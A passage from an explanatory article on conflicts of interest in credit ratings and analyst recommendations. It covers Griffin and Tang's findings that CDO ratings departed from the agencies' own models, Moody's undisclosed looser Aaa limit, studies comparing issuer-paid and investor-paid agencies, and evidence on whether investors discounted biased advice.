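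The errors followed patterns, whereas random errors would mostly have made any bias harder to detect. In every copy, errors were more common for bold recommendations, and they affected star analysts and large banks unevenly. Compared with a corrected 2007 copy, the affected recommendations were too optimistic in the copies from 2000 to 2002 and too pessimistic in those from 2003 to 2005. Two researchers studying the same years could therefore have measured different amounts of optimism because they downloaded the data at different times. The average three-day return after an upgrade was 2.30% in the 2004 copy and 3.02% in the corrected one. When Ljungqvist and colleagues repeated three standard tests, the results generally kept the same direction but often changed in size.

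The 2005 study of institutional investors used I/B/E/S recommendations, so its estimates may have been affected. Lin and McNichols took their recommendations from another supplier, Research Holdings. Michaely and Womack used First Call and checked it against Investext, a separate archive of brokers' reports. For the 107 companies that only the underwriter or only other analysts had recommended, they found five recommendations missing from First Call, too few to change their main results.

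## Did credit ratings depart from the agencies' own standards?

Researchers could test stock recommendations by comparing analysts who covered the same companies. That works less well for CDOs, because Moody's and S&P rated most of the same deals and usually agreed on what was AAA. But unlike stock analysts, the agencies had models and numerical standards, so researchers could check whether an agency had followed its own rules without first deciding whether the rules were any good.

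### The model's answer and the committee's

Griffin and Tang measured how far one agency's AAA ratings departed from its own model for 916 CDOs sold between January 1997 and December 2007. They do not name the agency, but it is one of the big three. Its first monitoring report on each CDO gave its assumptions about the pool and the loss rate its model produced for the AAA scenario. Griffin and Tang used that loss rate to calculate the share of the CDO that the model implied could be rated AAA. They then subtracted this from the share the agency had rated AAA to get the adjustment.

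Griffin and Tang used the agency's own assumptions, and both of their figures come from early in each CDO's life. Their comparison therefore doesn't depend on later collapses in the crisis, which may have been bad luck, or on gloomier assumptions, which could be criticized as hindsight.

The researchers first checked whether the agency's model was unusual. They fed the average features of each pool into a simple simulation, assuming that investors would recover 40% after a default. The simulation produced an average AAA share of 58%, compared with 63% from the agency's model. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. The agency's model was therefore fairly ordinary, though slightly more generous. This check would not reveal an error shared by both models.

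The ratings followed the model much less closely, with a correlation of 0.49. On average, 63.4% of a CDO qualified as AAA under the model, but the agency rated 75.5% AAA, an adjustment of 12.1 percentage points. For a CDO of average size, $634 million, that is about $77 million of extra AAA debt. The adjustment was upward in 84% of cases.

| What the pool held | CDOs | Model-implied AAA share | Actual AAA share | Average adjustment | Adjusted upward |
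|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 96 | 62.5% | 72.8% | 10.4 points | 78% |
| Company loans | 393 | 56.6% | 72.6% | 16.0 points | 98% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage securities | 373 | 71.7% | 79.8% | 8.1 points | 71% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 54 | 56.8% | 71.5% | 14.7 points | 89% |
| All | 916 | 63.4% | 75.5% | 12.1 points | 84% |

The agency made the largest adjustments to the deals that were riskiest according to the model. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model-implied shares, the model's average was 42.6% and the agency granted 69.4%. In the highest fifth, both figures were about 85%. The gap was widest for CDOs made from other CDOs, where the model's figure for the lowest fifth was 29% and the agency granted 76%. The adjustments therefore removed most of the differences between deals that the model's risk estimates implied.

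If the model was erratic, an honest committee could have produced some of this pattern by raising the AAA share where the model had set it too low. But an honest committee would also have lowered the share where the model had set it too high, and the actual committee rarely did.

The average adjustment also grew during the boom, from 6.2 points for 2003 and 2004 CDOs to 9.7 for 2005, 12.8 for 2006 and 18.2 for 2007. But it had been 10.7 points for CDOs up to 2002, so the agency was departing from its model well before the market's peak.

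### The agency's reasons

Fitch's 2006 criteria described ratings as the work of a committee and "not simply model output". Griffin and Tang tested three of the reasons the agencies gave for departing from their models: the pool manager's record, insurance on the AAA tranche, and standby credit. They also tested overcollateralization, the amount by which a CDO's assets exceed its debts.

Griffin and Tang used regressions to estimate how much of the variation in adjustments each factor explained. The manager's record, measured by the number of CDOs the manager had run, explained 0.5%. All four factors together explained 11%, but most of that came from overcollateralization. Its effect went in the wrong direction, since CDOs with more of it got smaller adjustments. The model-implied share alone explained 50%. After Griffin and Tang allowed for the model-implied share and overcollateralization,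 the three stated reasons added less than one percentage point.

Insured CDOs received adjustments about 4 points larger than similar uninsured ones. But only 6% of the CDOs had insurance, so insurance accounts for about a quarter of a point of the 12.1-point average adjustment.

Griffin and Tang also considered whether the agency might have relied more on its separate cash flow test. If a deal had strengths that only this test captured, it should have passed by a wide margin and received a larger adjustment. But among the 408 CDOs with the necessary data, those that passed by wider margins received slightly smaller adjustments.

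Griffin and Tang acknowledge that some unmeasured feature, closely related to the model-implied share, could have justified the adjustments. They had no measure of the quality of the legal documents and could not see market prices for most of the assets in the pools. But such a feature would have to be strongest in the deals with the highest modeled risk, and nobody has identified one.

### Did the adjusted ratings hold up?

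Griffin and Tang followed the AAA tranches until July 31, 2009, when only 37% of the AAA debt, by value, still had its original rating. They estimated how the adjustment related to how many notches a tranche later fell, controlling for the type of CDO, the year of issue and other features.

Larger adjustments predicted larger downgrades. An adjustment 10 percentage points larger was associated with 21% to 38% higher odds of a more severe downgrade. The published odds ratios, from 6.8 to 25.6, are for a 100-point increase, which could never happen. The relationship also held among CDOs made from company loans, so the mortgage collapse alone does not explain it.

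CDOs with insurance or more experienced managers also had more downgrades, although the agencies had named both as strengths. The insurance result may partly reflect the insurers' own troubles during the crisis.

But the agency itself decided on the downgrades. An analyst who re-ran the model in 2009 and gave less weight to the committee's original reasons would have cut the most heavily adjusted ratings furthest, whether or not those reasons were good. The downgrades show at least that the agency did not stand by its adjustments when conditions worsened.

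In 2009 Moody's and S&P stressed qualitative judgment in their new rating methods. Griffin and Tang think this was a step in the wrong direction, because in their data the rating model's output was more accurate than the final rating. They would prefer the agencies to publish more of their inputs and results, so that outsiders could argue about the model.

### A AAA standard that was really AA

The second finding concerns the default standards, which cap the probability of default for each grade. The agency published these standards in its manuals and software, and its report on each CDO recorded the standard it had used. The recorded standard should have matched the published one.

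In the 2012 *Journal of Finance* version of their study, Griffin and Tang found that 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the rating agency's published standard for AA, and barely 1% met its AAA standard. The practice then changed abruptly, and about 91% of the CDOs issued after April 1, 2007 met the AAA standard.

A looser standard makes the AAA tranche larger even if every assumption about the pool stays the same. For the invented loans used earlier, with a 10% chance of default, a 40% recovery rate and a correlation of 0.15, the model-implied AAA share is 71.5% under a AAA standard of 0.08%. If the agency quietly accepts 0.20% instead, the share rises to 74.3%. In Griffin and Tang's data, the looser standard added 2.7 points on average, which is small compared with the 12.1-point adjustment. But bankers often designed tranches that barely passed, so 2.7 points could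 decide whether a tranche qualified.

Griffin and Tang looked for an innocent explanation. They found that the agency's published standards had not changed since 2002, and they found no announcement of the April 2007 change on its website. An error in the data is unlikely because, for well over a year after April 2007, the agency's reports applied the old AAA standard to old CDOs and the published one to new deals.

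The agency was lenient with grades of BBB+ or higher, which made up about 95% of the rated debt. It usually met its published standard at BBB, and it was stricter than that standard for the lowest junk grades.

This departure is harder to defend than the adjustments. A committee can say it raised one CDO's AAA share because of something it knew about that CDO, whereas applying a lower standard to nearly every deal involves no judgment about any particular one. But the data do not show who chose the standard or why, and an agency might have believed its published table was too strict.

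Griffin and Tang also estimated the combined effect of the adjustments and the looser standard, and concluded that AAA tranches on average had only enough protection for a BBB rating. A smaller tranche from the same pool would still have qualified as AAA, so not all of this debt was of BBB quality. To reach their estimate that the 916 CDOs were overvalued by $86 billion, they priced each whole AAA tranche at the lower rating that its protection supported. Repricing only the extra AAA debt, about a fifth of the average tranche, would give a much smaller figure.

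### What Moody's admitted

Moody's has admitted to a similar departure from its own standards and given its reasons. In January 2017 it paid nearly $864 million to settle claims by the federal government, 21 states and the District of Columbia, and it acknowledged a detailed account of its conduct in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. The settlement does not identify the agency that Griffin and Tang studied, which remains anonymous.

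Moody's had a published table of expected losses, developed in 1989, that set a limit for each grade and maturity. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's account, an internal memo of March 18, 2004 warned that Moody's "may not be able to compete in synthetics" with its Aaa standard. On April 15 a senior committee allowed analysts to use a looser limit for the Aaa tranches of some synthetic CDOs. The new limit was the geometric mean of the Aaa limit and the limit for the next grade down, Aa1. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If the limits were 0.01% and 0.09% (invented figures), the new one would be:

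√(0.01% × 0.09%) = 0.03%

The new limit would be three times the published one.

According to the committee's minutes, it made the change because the Aaa limit was far more conservative than the others when compared with past company defaults, and because this had become "a serious business issue for synthetics". The committee called the geometric mean "certainly ad hoc" but apparently justified, set up a team to study the whole table, and decided not to announce the change.

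The technical reason may well have been right. If the Aaa limit was out of line with the rest of the table, correcting it would have made the ratings more consistent. But when the team proposed a revision in 2005, the committee first accepted it conditionally, then rejected it. Moody's published limits stayed in place while analysts used a looser limit for Aaa.

By 2005 Moody's had extended the looser limit to CDOs that owned their assets. In May 2006 the committee let every structured finance group choose among the published limit, the geometric mean of the Aaa and Aa1 limits, and the ordinary average of the two. In the invented example, the ordinary average would be 0.05%, five times the published limit.

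Many of the banks that arranged CDOs knew about the change, but Moody's never told the market as a whole. It built the looser limit into the rating software it gave to the public, where users could not easily have noticed it. In its code of conduct, Moody's promised to disclose material changes in its methods.

Moody's analysts took the difference into account when it affected their own work. In May 2007 they began assuming a higher risk of default for Aaa tranches that went into new CDOs. One analyst explained that the Aaa rating on those tranches "was based on the geo mean and not the hurdle" (the published limit), but investors who held the same tranches did not have this explanation.

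Moody's went back to the published limits for Aaa tranches in November 2008, again without telling investors. When it removed the looser limit from its software in 2010, it described the result as about half a notch more conservative, but did not mention that the looser limit had been there. Half a notch is far less than the distance from AAA to BBB, so the looser limit alone could not account for a gap as large as the one Griffin and Tang found at the agency they studied. But Griffin and colleagues later found that both S&P and Moody's rated more debt AAA than their models allowed.

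According to the same account, Moody's models discounted future losses, because a dollar lost in ten years costs an investor less than a dollar lost today, but Moody's did not discount the loss limits in its table. At an interest rate of 5%, a $1 million loss ten years away counts as about $614,000. A tranche could therefore meet the limit more easily when interest rates were high. One analyst called this "wrong" in December 2004, and another estimated the largest effect over ten years at one notch. Moody's kept the mismatch when it rejected the new table.

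Moody's acknowledged the facts, including its use of a looser limit than the one it published. The Justice Department summarized these facts as a failure by Moody's to follow its own rating standards. The settlement agreement contained no finding that the company had broken the law and no admission of liability, as Moody's (2017) stressed when announcing it. The company also said that it "stands behind the integrity of its ratings, methodologies and processes".

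### Two departments, one model

An agency can also use the right model and standard but feed in generous assumptions. After the crisis, the agencies conceded that their correlation assumptions had been too low, but said the assumptions were based on past data and not influenced by business interests. Griffin and Tang's 2011 paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, tested that claim by comparing two departments of one agency. The ratings department dealt with the banks and rated new CDOs. The surveillance department used the same model to monitor the CDOs afterwards.

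They studied 355 CDOs for which the first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating. The surveillance analysts were more pessimistic on average about both of the main inputs:

| | Surveillance more pessimistic | Surveillance more optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between defaults | 58.6% of CDOs | 38.9% |
| Average quality of the pool, by a notch or more | 36.8% of CDOs | 9.9% |

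On average, the differences raised the loss rate in the AAA scenario from 32.5% to 34.1%, which cut the model-implied AAA share by the same 1.6 percentage points.

The surveillance analysts had information that the ratings analysts lacked, since a CDO's manager often bought some of the assets after the rating. But Griffin and Tang found similar differences between the two departments for CDOs whose pools had been nearly complete from the start. The differences also appeared before 2007, so the mortgage market's collapse does not explain them. The gap in correlations was close to zero in the early years, however, and widened from 2005 to 2007. The surveillance department's higher correlations predicted later downgrades, which suggests that those assumptions were more accurate, but its lower assessments of the pools' quality did not predict downgrades.

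Griffin and Tang found that if the agency had used the surveillance department's figures, 19.7% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche whose break-even default rate did not exceed the scenario default rate, as the agency required. The agency had not downgraded any of these tranches by the date of the surveillance report.

The 19.7% is an imperfect measure of bias, because where bankers had designed tranches to pass narrowly, even unbiased revisions would have pushed some of them below the threshold. The average shift toward pessimism is better evidence that the original assumptions leaned toward optimism. The 19.7% is more useful as evidence of how the agency responded, since the agency had calculations that undermined its AAA ratings and did not change the ratings.

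The surveillance analysts might have been better at the job, but Griffin and Tang think this unlikely because the ratings analysts reportedly had higher pay and more colleagues. They favour the explanation that the ratings department faced more pressure to please the banks. An analyst in regular contact with bankers might also have sincerely come to share their optimism, and this comparison can't distinguish that from the effect of pressure.

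Moody's employees sometimes discussed correlation assumptions and business together. In March 2004 an analyst who had consulted several banks told managers that Moody's would not get to rate any of the banks' synthetic CDOs unless it required about as much protection as S&P did, and that higher correlations would make Aaa "even harder to achieve". The following February, managers noted that new correlations for asset-backed securities had apparently "made us more competitive". But when Moody's had tested its proposed correlations on four CDOs, the new approach was more lenient than the old one for two, about the same for one and stricter for another.

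### Mortgage securities

Moody's also said that its ratings of mortgage securities measured expected loss, which depends partly on the size of the tranche. Suppose one tranche absorbs a pool's losses between 5% and 6%, and another absorbs them between 5% and 25%. Both default if the pool loses more than 5%. But if it loses 6%, investors in the first tranche lose everything, while investors in the second lose a twentieth of their money.

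In 2001 Moody's adopted a tool for rating mortgage securities that did not calculate expected loss for any tranche below Aaa. Instead, it used simple arithmetic designed to reproduce the ratings of an earlier model that had calculated expected loss. Moody's had separate rules that required more protection for thin tranches, but these did not calculate expected loss either. The tool also assumed that a tranche with protection equal to the pool's expected loss deserved a B2 rating, a junk grade. A January 2007 memo said that this was "NOT correct" and advised staff to avoid describing the B2 level of protection and the pool's expected loss as the same, because the topic was "pretty sensitive".

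In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a preliminary calculation had found "our ratings are 4 notches off". The government's account doesn't say which tranches the calculation covered or whether the ratings were too high. A year earlier, managers had decided to look more closely at the problem, but their stated aim was to change the required protection as little as possible. Like S&P when it updated its CDO model, they had a preferred result before they did the analysis.

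In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010), Adam Ashcraft, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and James Vickery found that the agencies had failed to use simple information when rating mortgage securities, according to Griffin and Tang's summary. They also documented a decline in standards from mid-2005 to mid-2007, the same years in which Griffin and Tang found growing adjustments to CDOs.

Comparing a rating with the agency's own model would miss this kind of failure, because an agency can follow its rules exactly and still ignore useful facts. If the ratings of mortgage securities were too generous, the agencies' models also produced AAA shares that were too large for the CDOs that held them, because the models took those ratings as given. For these CDOs, the adjustment counts only the leniency that the agency added to the model's result.

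## Did payment cause the lenient ratings, or was it a shared mistake?

Griffin and Tang found that the agencies rated more debt AAA than their own models allowed, but the models may also have been too lenient. If agencies, banks and investors all made the same mistake about the housing market, ratings would have been too high no matter who paid for them. Researchers have therefore looked for cases in which payment varied while market conditions stayed the same.

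### The case for a shared mistake

American house prices had not fallen far nationwide since the 1930s. The default records behind the agencies' models came mostly from years when a borrower in trouble could sell the house or refinance. Benmelech and Dlugosz think one of the main causes of the failed ratings was heavy reliance on models that ignored the chance of defaults rising everywhere at once, though they describe their evidence for this as anecdotal.

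The banks acted on the same belief and lost money. By October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on CDOs backed by mortgage and similar securities, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. Losses this large are hard to explain if the firms knew the ratings were inflated, although a bank can be left holding securities it had meant to sell.

The economists Coval, Jurek and Stafford argued in 2009 that a small mistake does much more damage in a CDO than in an ordinary bond. The invented loans used earlier show why. Each had an estimated 10% chance of default, a 40% recovery rate and a correlation of 0.15 with the others, so a AAA tranche of the pool needed a cushion of 28.5%. Suppose the pool also has a thin BBB slice that loses everything if pool losses pass 17.9%, which should happen 2% of the time. A CDO buys such slices from many similar pools, and the analyst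 assumes a correlation of 0.2 between pools. The same formula, applied to the slices, shows that the CDO's AAA tranche needs a cushion of 23.6%.

Both AAA tranches now meet the 0.08% standard exactly. The table shows what happens to them if the loans are riskier than the analyst thought:

| True chance that a loan defaults | Risk to the pool's AAA tranche | Risk to the BBB slice | Risk to the CDO's AAA tranche |
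|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as estimated | 0.08% | 2.0% | 0.08% |
| 15% | 0.6% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 17.9% | 27% |

If the analyst's estimate for the loans is half the true figure, the mortgage pool's AAA tranche is about 27 times as risky as it should be, and the CDO's is more than 300 times as risky. If that estimate is right but the correlation between pools is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the risk to the CDO's AAA tranche still rises from 0.08% to 1.4%.

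Real CDOs were vulnerable to such mistakes. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs sold between 2005 and 2007. On average, 70% of the securities in them were backed by home loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs that depended on housing. About three-quarters of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006, so most borrowers had bought or refinanced near the top of the same market.

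### How much did AAA securities lose?

Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig studied mortgage securities not backed by the government's housing agencies. According to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, they found that total losses up to December 2013 were less than $350 billion, about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, quotes their finding that AAA tranches backed by subprime loans had lost 0.42% of their principal on average, compared with 2.2% for those backed by prime loans.

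Ospina and Uhlig accept that even 0.42% is a large loss for AAA debt. It is about 76 times Moody's benchmark for a AAA security, an expected loss of 0.0055% over ten years (Wojtowicz 2012, *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*). But the benchmark is an average over good and bad decades. Assuming AAA tranches lost nothing in ordinary decades, the ratings would have met the benchmark if a decade this bad came once in 760 years. That frequency seems optimistic, but the losses are far smaller than the mass downgrades suggested.

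The AAA ratings of CDOs were much less accurate than those of the mortgage securities themselves. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, identified 727 CDOs backed by mortgage and similar securities, worth $641 billion, and estimated that they would eventually lose $420 billion. Suppose 80% of this debt was AAA, as in Griffin and Tang's sample, and every lower tranche lost everything. The lower tranches would have absorbed $128 billion, leaving the AAA holders to lose $292 billion, or 57% of the AAA debt. This matches the table above, where a mistake about loans does limited harm to the first AAA tranche and ruins the second. The pattern would be the same whether the agencies made the mistake honestly or because it suited them.

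### Thousands of downgrades, one housing slump

Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of pooled securities in 2007 and 2008. Most of these downgrades had the same cause, so they count for much less than their number suggests. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations a set of related ones is worth with this formula:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × c]

Here n is the number of securities and c is the correlation between their outcomes. With 36,346 securities, the effective number is five if the correlation is 0.2 and two if it is 0.5. Adding more securities from the same crisis hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ c.

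Mass downgrades could have happened even if every rating had been right. Wojtowicz ran simplified CDOs through the standard rating model and found that expected losses on their tranches rose steeply when the underlying bonds became riskier. A recession makes most bonds riskier at the same time, so it can push a whole class of sound CDO tranches down several grades.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between types of security. A study by Cornaggia and colleagues, described in Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, examined Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Pooled and tranched securities were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and they also defaulted unusually often for their grades. Payment could explain this, but so could the slump, since these securities depended most on housing.

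Comparing securities that went through the same conditions avoids the problem. If two agencies rate the same bond, or one agency rates two similar deals for different clients, the slump affects both sides of the comparison.

### When S&P began to charge issuers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P went on charging investors until July 1974. For four years, therefore, the two agencies rated the same company bonds under different arrangements. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Their measure is the change in the gap between the agencies:

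effect = (S&P − Moody's, after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before 1974)

Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, as if S&P had moved only one bond in five up by a category. The yield investors demanded fell by roughly 10 basis points (0.10%), which saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

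The comparison with Moody's controls for anything that changed the risk of bonds in general, such as the 1974 recession. It does not control for a change at S&P alone, such as a decision that its old ratings were too strict. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or were of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Payment by issuers explains that pattern better than a general change in S&P's standards would.

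*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) uses the same switch to argue that payment improved ratings. An issuer that pays an agency may be more willing to show it unpublished information, such as sales plans. After the switch, agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies that charged investors. The issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits, which suggests that some of the optimism was justified.

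Better information could explain part of what Jiang and colleagues found. A weak company has more to gain by disclosing good news, and an agency may look harder at a large issue that pays a large fee. But better information and leniency caused by payment can occur together. An agency that uses private information to rank bonds correctly, then raises every grade by a notch, will predict defaults better than before and still be too generous.

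Other research on company bonds supports the agencies. In 2003, Covitz and Harrison, two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether agencies held back bad news about their more valuable clients by measuring how far bond prices had moved before rating changes. They concluded that agencies cared more about their reputations than about pleasing issuers. But investors could judge an agency's record on company debt more easily than on CDOs.

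### Clients who mattered more

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had higher ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not have lower default rates. The higher ratings therefore don't seem to reflect favorable information the agencies had learned about these companies. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to press for a good rating.

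A rating agency can also have an interest in a company through its own shareholders. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds of companies in which these two investors had important holdings. The difference was greater when the holdings were larger and longer. S&P had no such owners and serves as the control, as Moody's did in the 1970s study.

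The most detailed evidence on pooled securities comes from *Structured Debt Ratings*, in which Efing and Hau (2015) tested whether agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. Their main sample was 672 deals that 157 issuers sold between 1999 and 2011. Moody's, S&P or Fitch rated each deal, and some deals had several raters, so the sample contains 1,404 deal-agency pairs.

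They first turned each deal's letter grades into a single number. Compared with AAA tranches, investors typically demanded an extra 26 basis points on A tranches, 78 on BBB tranches and 261 on junk. Weighting these by the size of each tranche gives the deal's score, and a lower score means better ratings. For example, if an agency rates 85% of a deal AAA, 10% A and 5% BBB, the score is:

0.85 × 0 + 0.10 × 26 + 0.05 × 78 = 6.5 basis points

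An agency that rated the 5% slice A instead would give the deal a score of 3.9.

Efing and Hau then measured the business between each issuer and each agency as the face value of everything the agency rated for that issuer in the six months before and after the deal. Over the whole period, Bank of America gave S&P $157 billion of business and Fitch $89 billion, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave each of them $164 billion. Because some issuers gave one agency much more business than another, the researchers could compare different agencies' ratings for the same issuer, which rules out the explanation that big issuers had better reputations or more skill. They also controlled for late payments on the loans, insurance, cash reserves and other signs of risk.

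Efing and Hau calculate that an issuer that gave an agency about 4.2 times as much business (one standard deviation) received a score 41% lower, where lower is better. They use a common approximation for logarithms, and the exact figure is about 34%. The average score is 10 basis points, so the improvement is 3 to 4 basis points, equivalent to raising roughly 7% of a deal from BBB to A.

The same difference in business lowered the score by about 49% for deals issued from 2004 to 2006, compared with 22% for deals issued before 2004 or after 2008. All three agencies favoured their bigger clients, S&P and Fitch more strongly than Moody's. For the tenth of issuers that gave Moody's the most business, 26% of the average deal was rated below Aaa, compared with 33% for all issuers. Better loans don't explain this leniency, since 1.44% of the loans in these issuers' pools were seriously late after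 nine months, compared with 1.24% overall.

However, 620 of the 672 deals were European, so the main sample is not a direct test of the American subprime market. Efing and Hau found a similar effect in a larger set of 4,337 deals, but most of those lacked some risk data. Causation may also run the other way, because an issuer may send more deals to whichever agency honestly thinks best of its loans. Big clients gained more on deals with many tranches, which fits favouritism, but it fits this explanation equally well because agencies disagree more about complex deals.

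He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found, according to Efing and Hau, that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from issuers with a large market share, as if allowing for favourable ratings. But large issuers may have sold riskier loans for reasons unrelated to favourable ratings. An issuer's market share is the same whichever agency rates the deal, so it cannot show whether two agencies treated the same issuer differently.

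### When an investor-paid agency arrived

Egan-Jones is a small American rating agency that charges investors. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) examined how S&P's ratings of a company changed after Egan-Jones began covering it. The study followed 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, according to a digest by the CFA Institute (2014), a professional body for investment managers. Xia used a standard model to estimate each company's risk of default and measured how closely S&P's ratings followed those estimates.

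S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to this risk after Egan-Jones arrived. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades carried more news. S&P responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. If S&P had just been learning from another opinion, it should have responded to higher ratings too. It looks more as if S&P did not want investors to see it as the lenient agency.

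Xia's study is only indirect evidence about payment, because issuers paid S&P both before and after Egan-Jones began covering them. It shows that S&P could have tracked risk more closely before then, with the same people and the same source of income. This counts against attributing lenient company ratings entirely to an honest mistake. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have started when investors were becoming worried about a company. S&P might then have paid closer attention anyway.

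Comparisons between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies have given mixed results. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) found that Rapid Ratings, another agency that charges users, was timelier and more accurate than Moody's. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found no consistent advantage for either arrangement. S&P's company ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. But Egan-Jones revised its ratings more often and made fewer multi-notch downgrades.

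These agencies differ in much besides who pays them, including their size and access to companies' private information. If, as Xia's result suggests, S&P became more careful with companies that Egan-Jones also rated, comparing the two agencies' ratings of those companies would understate how lenient S&P was elsewhere.

Investor-paid agencies are an imperfect standard because they also have conflicts. An investor who has bet that a bond's price will fall would want a low rating. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official recognition. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the agency had said it did not know whether its subscribers stood to gain or lose from particular securities, although its staff sometimes did.

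### How much can payment account for?

The change at S&P in 1974 comes closest to isolating the effect of payment, because the agency's income changed while the bonds' other rater stayed the same. It suggests that payment raised ratings on ordinary company bonds by about a fifth of a category, though part of that increase may reflect better information. There is no equivalent for CDOs, since the big agencies charged issuers throughout the CDO boom. Efing and Hau's estimate concerns the right kind of security, but it measures only how much better an agency treated its big clients than its small ones, so it would miss leniency that applied equally to every client.

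None of these effects is nearly large enough to turn a BBB security into a AAA one. The invented CDO above gives a rough idea of how leniency and error combine. In Griffin and Tang's data, the agency raised the AAA share of CDOs backed by mortgage and similar securities by an average of 8.1 percentage points beyond its model. Suppose the committee does the same here, which cuts the AAA tranche's cushion from 23.6% to 15.5%:

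| True chance that a loan defaults | Risk to the AAA tranche the model allows | Risk with 8.1 extra points of AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as estimated | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| 15% | 4.1% | 13% |
| 20% | 27% | 49% |

With the right estimate, leniency makes the tranche about six times as risky as it should be, but the tranche would still default only about once in 200 cases. The mistaken estimate raises the risk far more, and leniency then almost doubles it. On these figures, a shared mistake can explain most of the CDO collapse, while payment better explains why the agencies' departures from their models so often favoured the issuer.

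This split may still understate the influence of payment, because it treats the wrong estimates as honest. S&P's managers had set commercial goals for a new CDO model, and Moody's staff had discussed how higher correlations would affect their business. An agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake about house prices, but it would have had less reason to delay correcting it.

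## Did investors see through the bias?

Investors who know that an expert favors whoever pays can allow for the bias. If a bank's analyst rates seven of ten shares "buy" when only the best four deserve it, an investor who knows this will not overpay for the seven, but still loses information, because the label no longer separates the best four from the next three. An investor who doesn't know may also lose money.

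### Share prices and banking revenue

In *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) looked for signs of this allowance in share prices. They matched the revenue breakdowns of 232 banks and brokers to 110,493 recommendations by 4,089 analysts between 1994 and 2003. They measured an analyst's conflict by the percentage of the employer's revenue that came from investment banking, which averaged about 14%, and from trading commissions, which averaged about 29%. Commissions also reward optimism, because anyone can act on a buy recommendation but mostly existing shareholders act on a sell recommendation. An individual analyst has little influence over the employer's revenue mix, so companies' choice of the most enthusiastic bank cannot easily explain the results.

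Analysts at firms that relied more on banking were slightly more optimistic. About 26% of recommendations were above the median for the same company. When banking's share of revenue was 12 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), that figure rose by about 1.5 points. Commissions had a much smaller effect.

Investors reacted less to upgrades from heavily conflicted analysts and more to their downgrades. This is what we would expect if investors allowed for the conflict, because an analyst who criticises a potential client probably means it. When an analyst added a share to the "strong buy" list, its price rose 2.4% more than the market over three days, on average, but the rise was 0.31 percentage points smaller at firms where banking's share of revenue was 12 points higher. When an analyst removed a share from the list, its price fell 4.3% relative to the market, and the fall was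 0.42 points larger for the same difference in revenue share. Trading volume showed the same pattern. Investors made these allowances even during the boom of the late 1990s, when banking revenue had its strongest effect on recommendations.

Agrawal and Chen found no clear relation between analysts' conflicts and stock returns in the year after a recommendation, and concluded that the market had discounted biased advice correctly. Their estimates are too imprecise to establish that. For new "strong buys", a 12-point higher share of revenue from banking was associated with a return about 1.3 points a year lower, with a margin of error from 3.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Their measure of conflict also treats a bank's clients and non-clients alike, which would dilute any favouritism that analysts reserved for clients.

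Michaely and Womack's comparison, which did separate clients from non-clients, suggests that investors didn't discount underwriters' recommendations enough. Share prices rose less after underwriters' "buys" than after other analysts', but the underwriters' picks still did much worse than the others over the next year. Michaely and Womack studied newly listed companies, which are harder to value than the established companies that make up much of Agrawal and Chen's sample.

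### Large and small traders

A share price reflects the trades of whoever has the most money, so it can seem to be based on good information while many smaller investors are losing. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) used the size of trades on the New York Stock Exchange to separate individuals from institutions. They attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions, and ignored those in between. They based these cut-offs on a sample of trades from 1990 and 1991 in which the traders' identities were known.

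Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so the researchers worked out which side had started it. If the price was closer to what sellers were asking, they assumed that an eager buyer had accepted it. They then calculated:

trade imbalance = (trades started by buyers − trades started by sellers) ÷ (all trades)

If buyers start 60 of 100 trades, the imbalance is 0.2. The researchers compared the imbalance on the day of a recommendation and the day after with the share's normal imbalance that year.

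| Recommendation from an unaffiliated analyst | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
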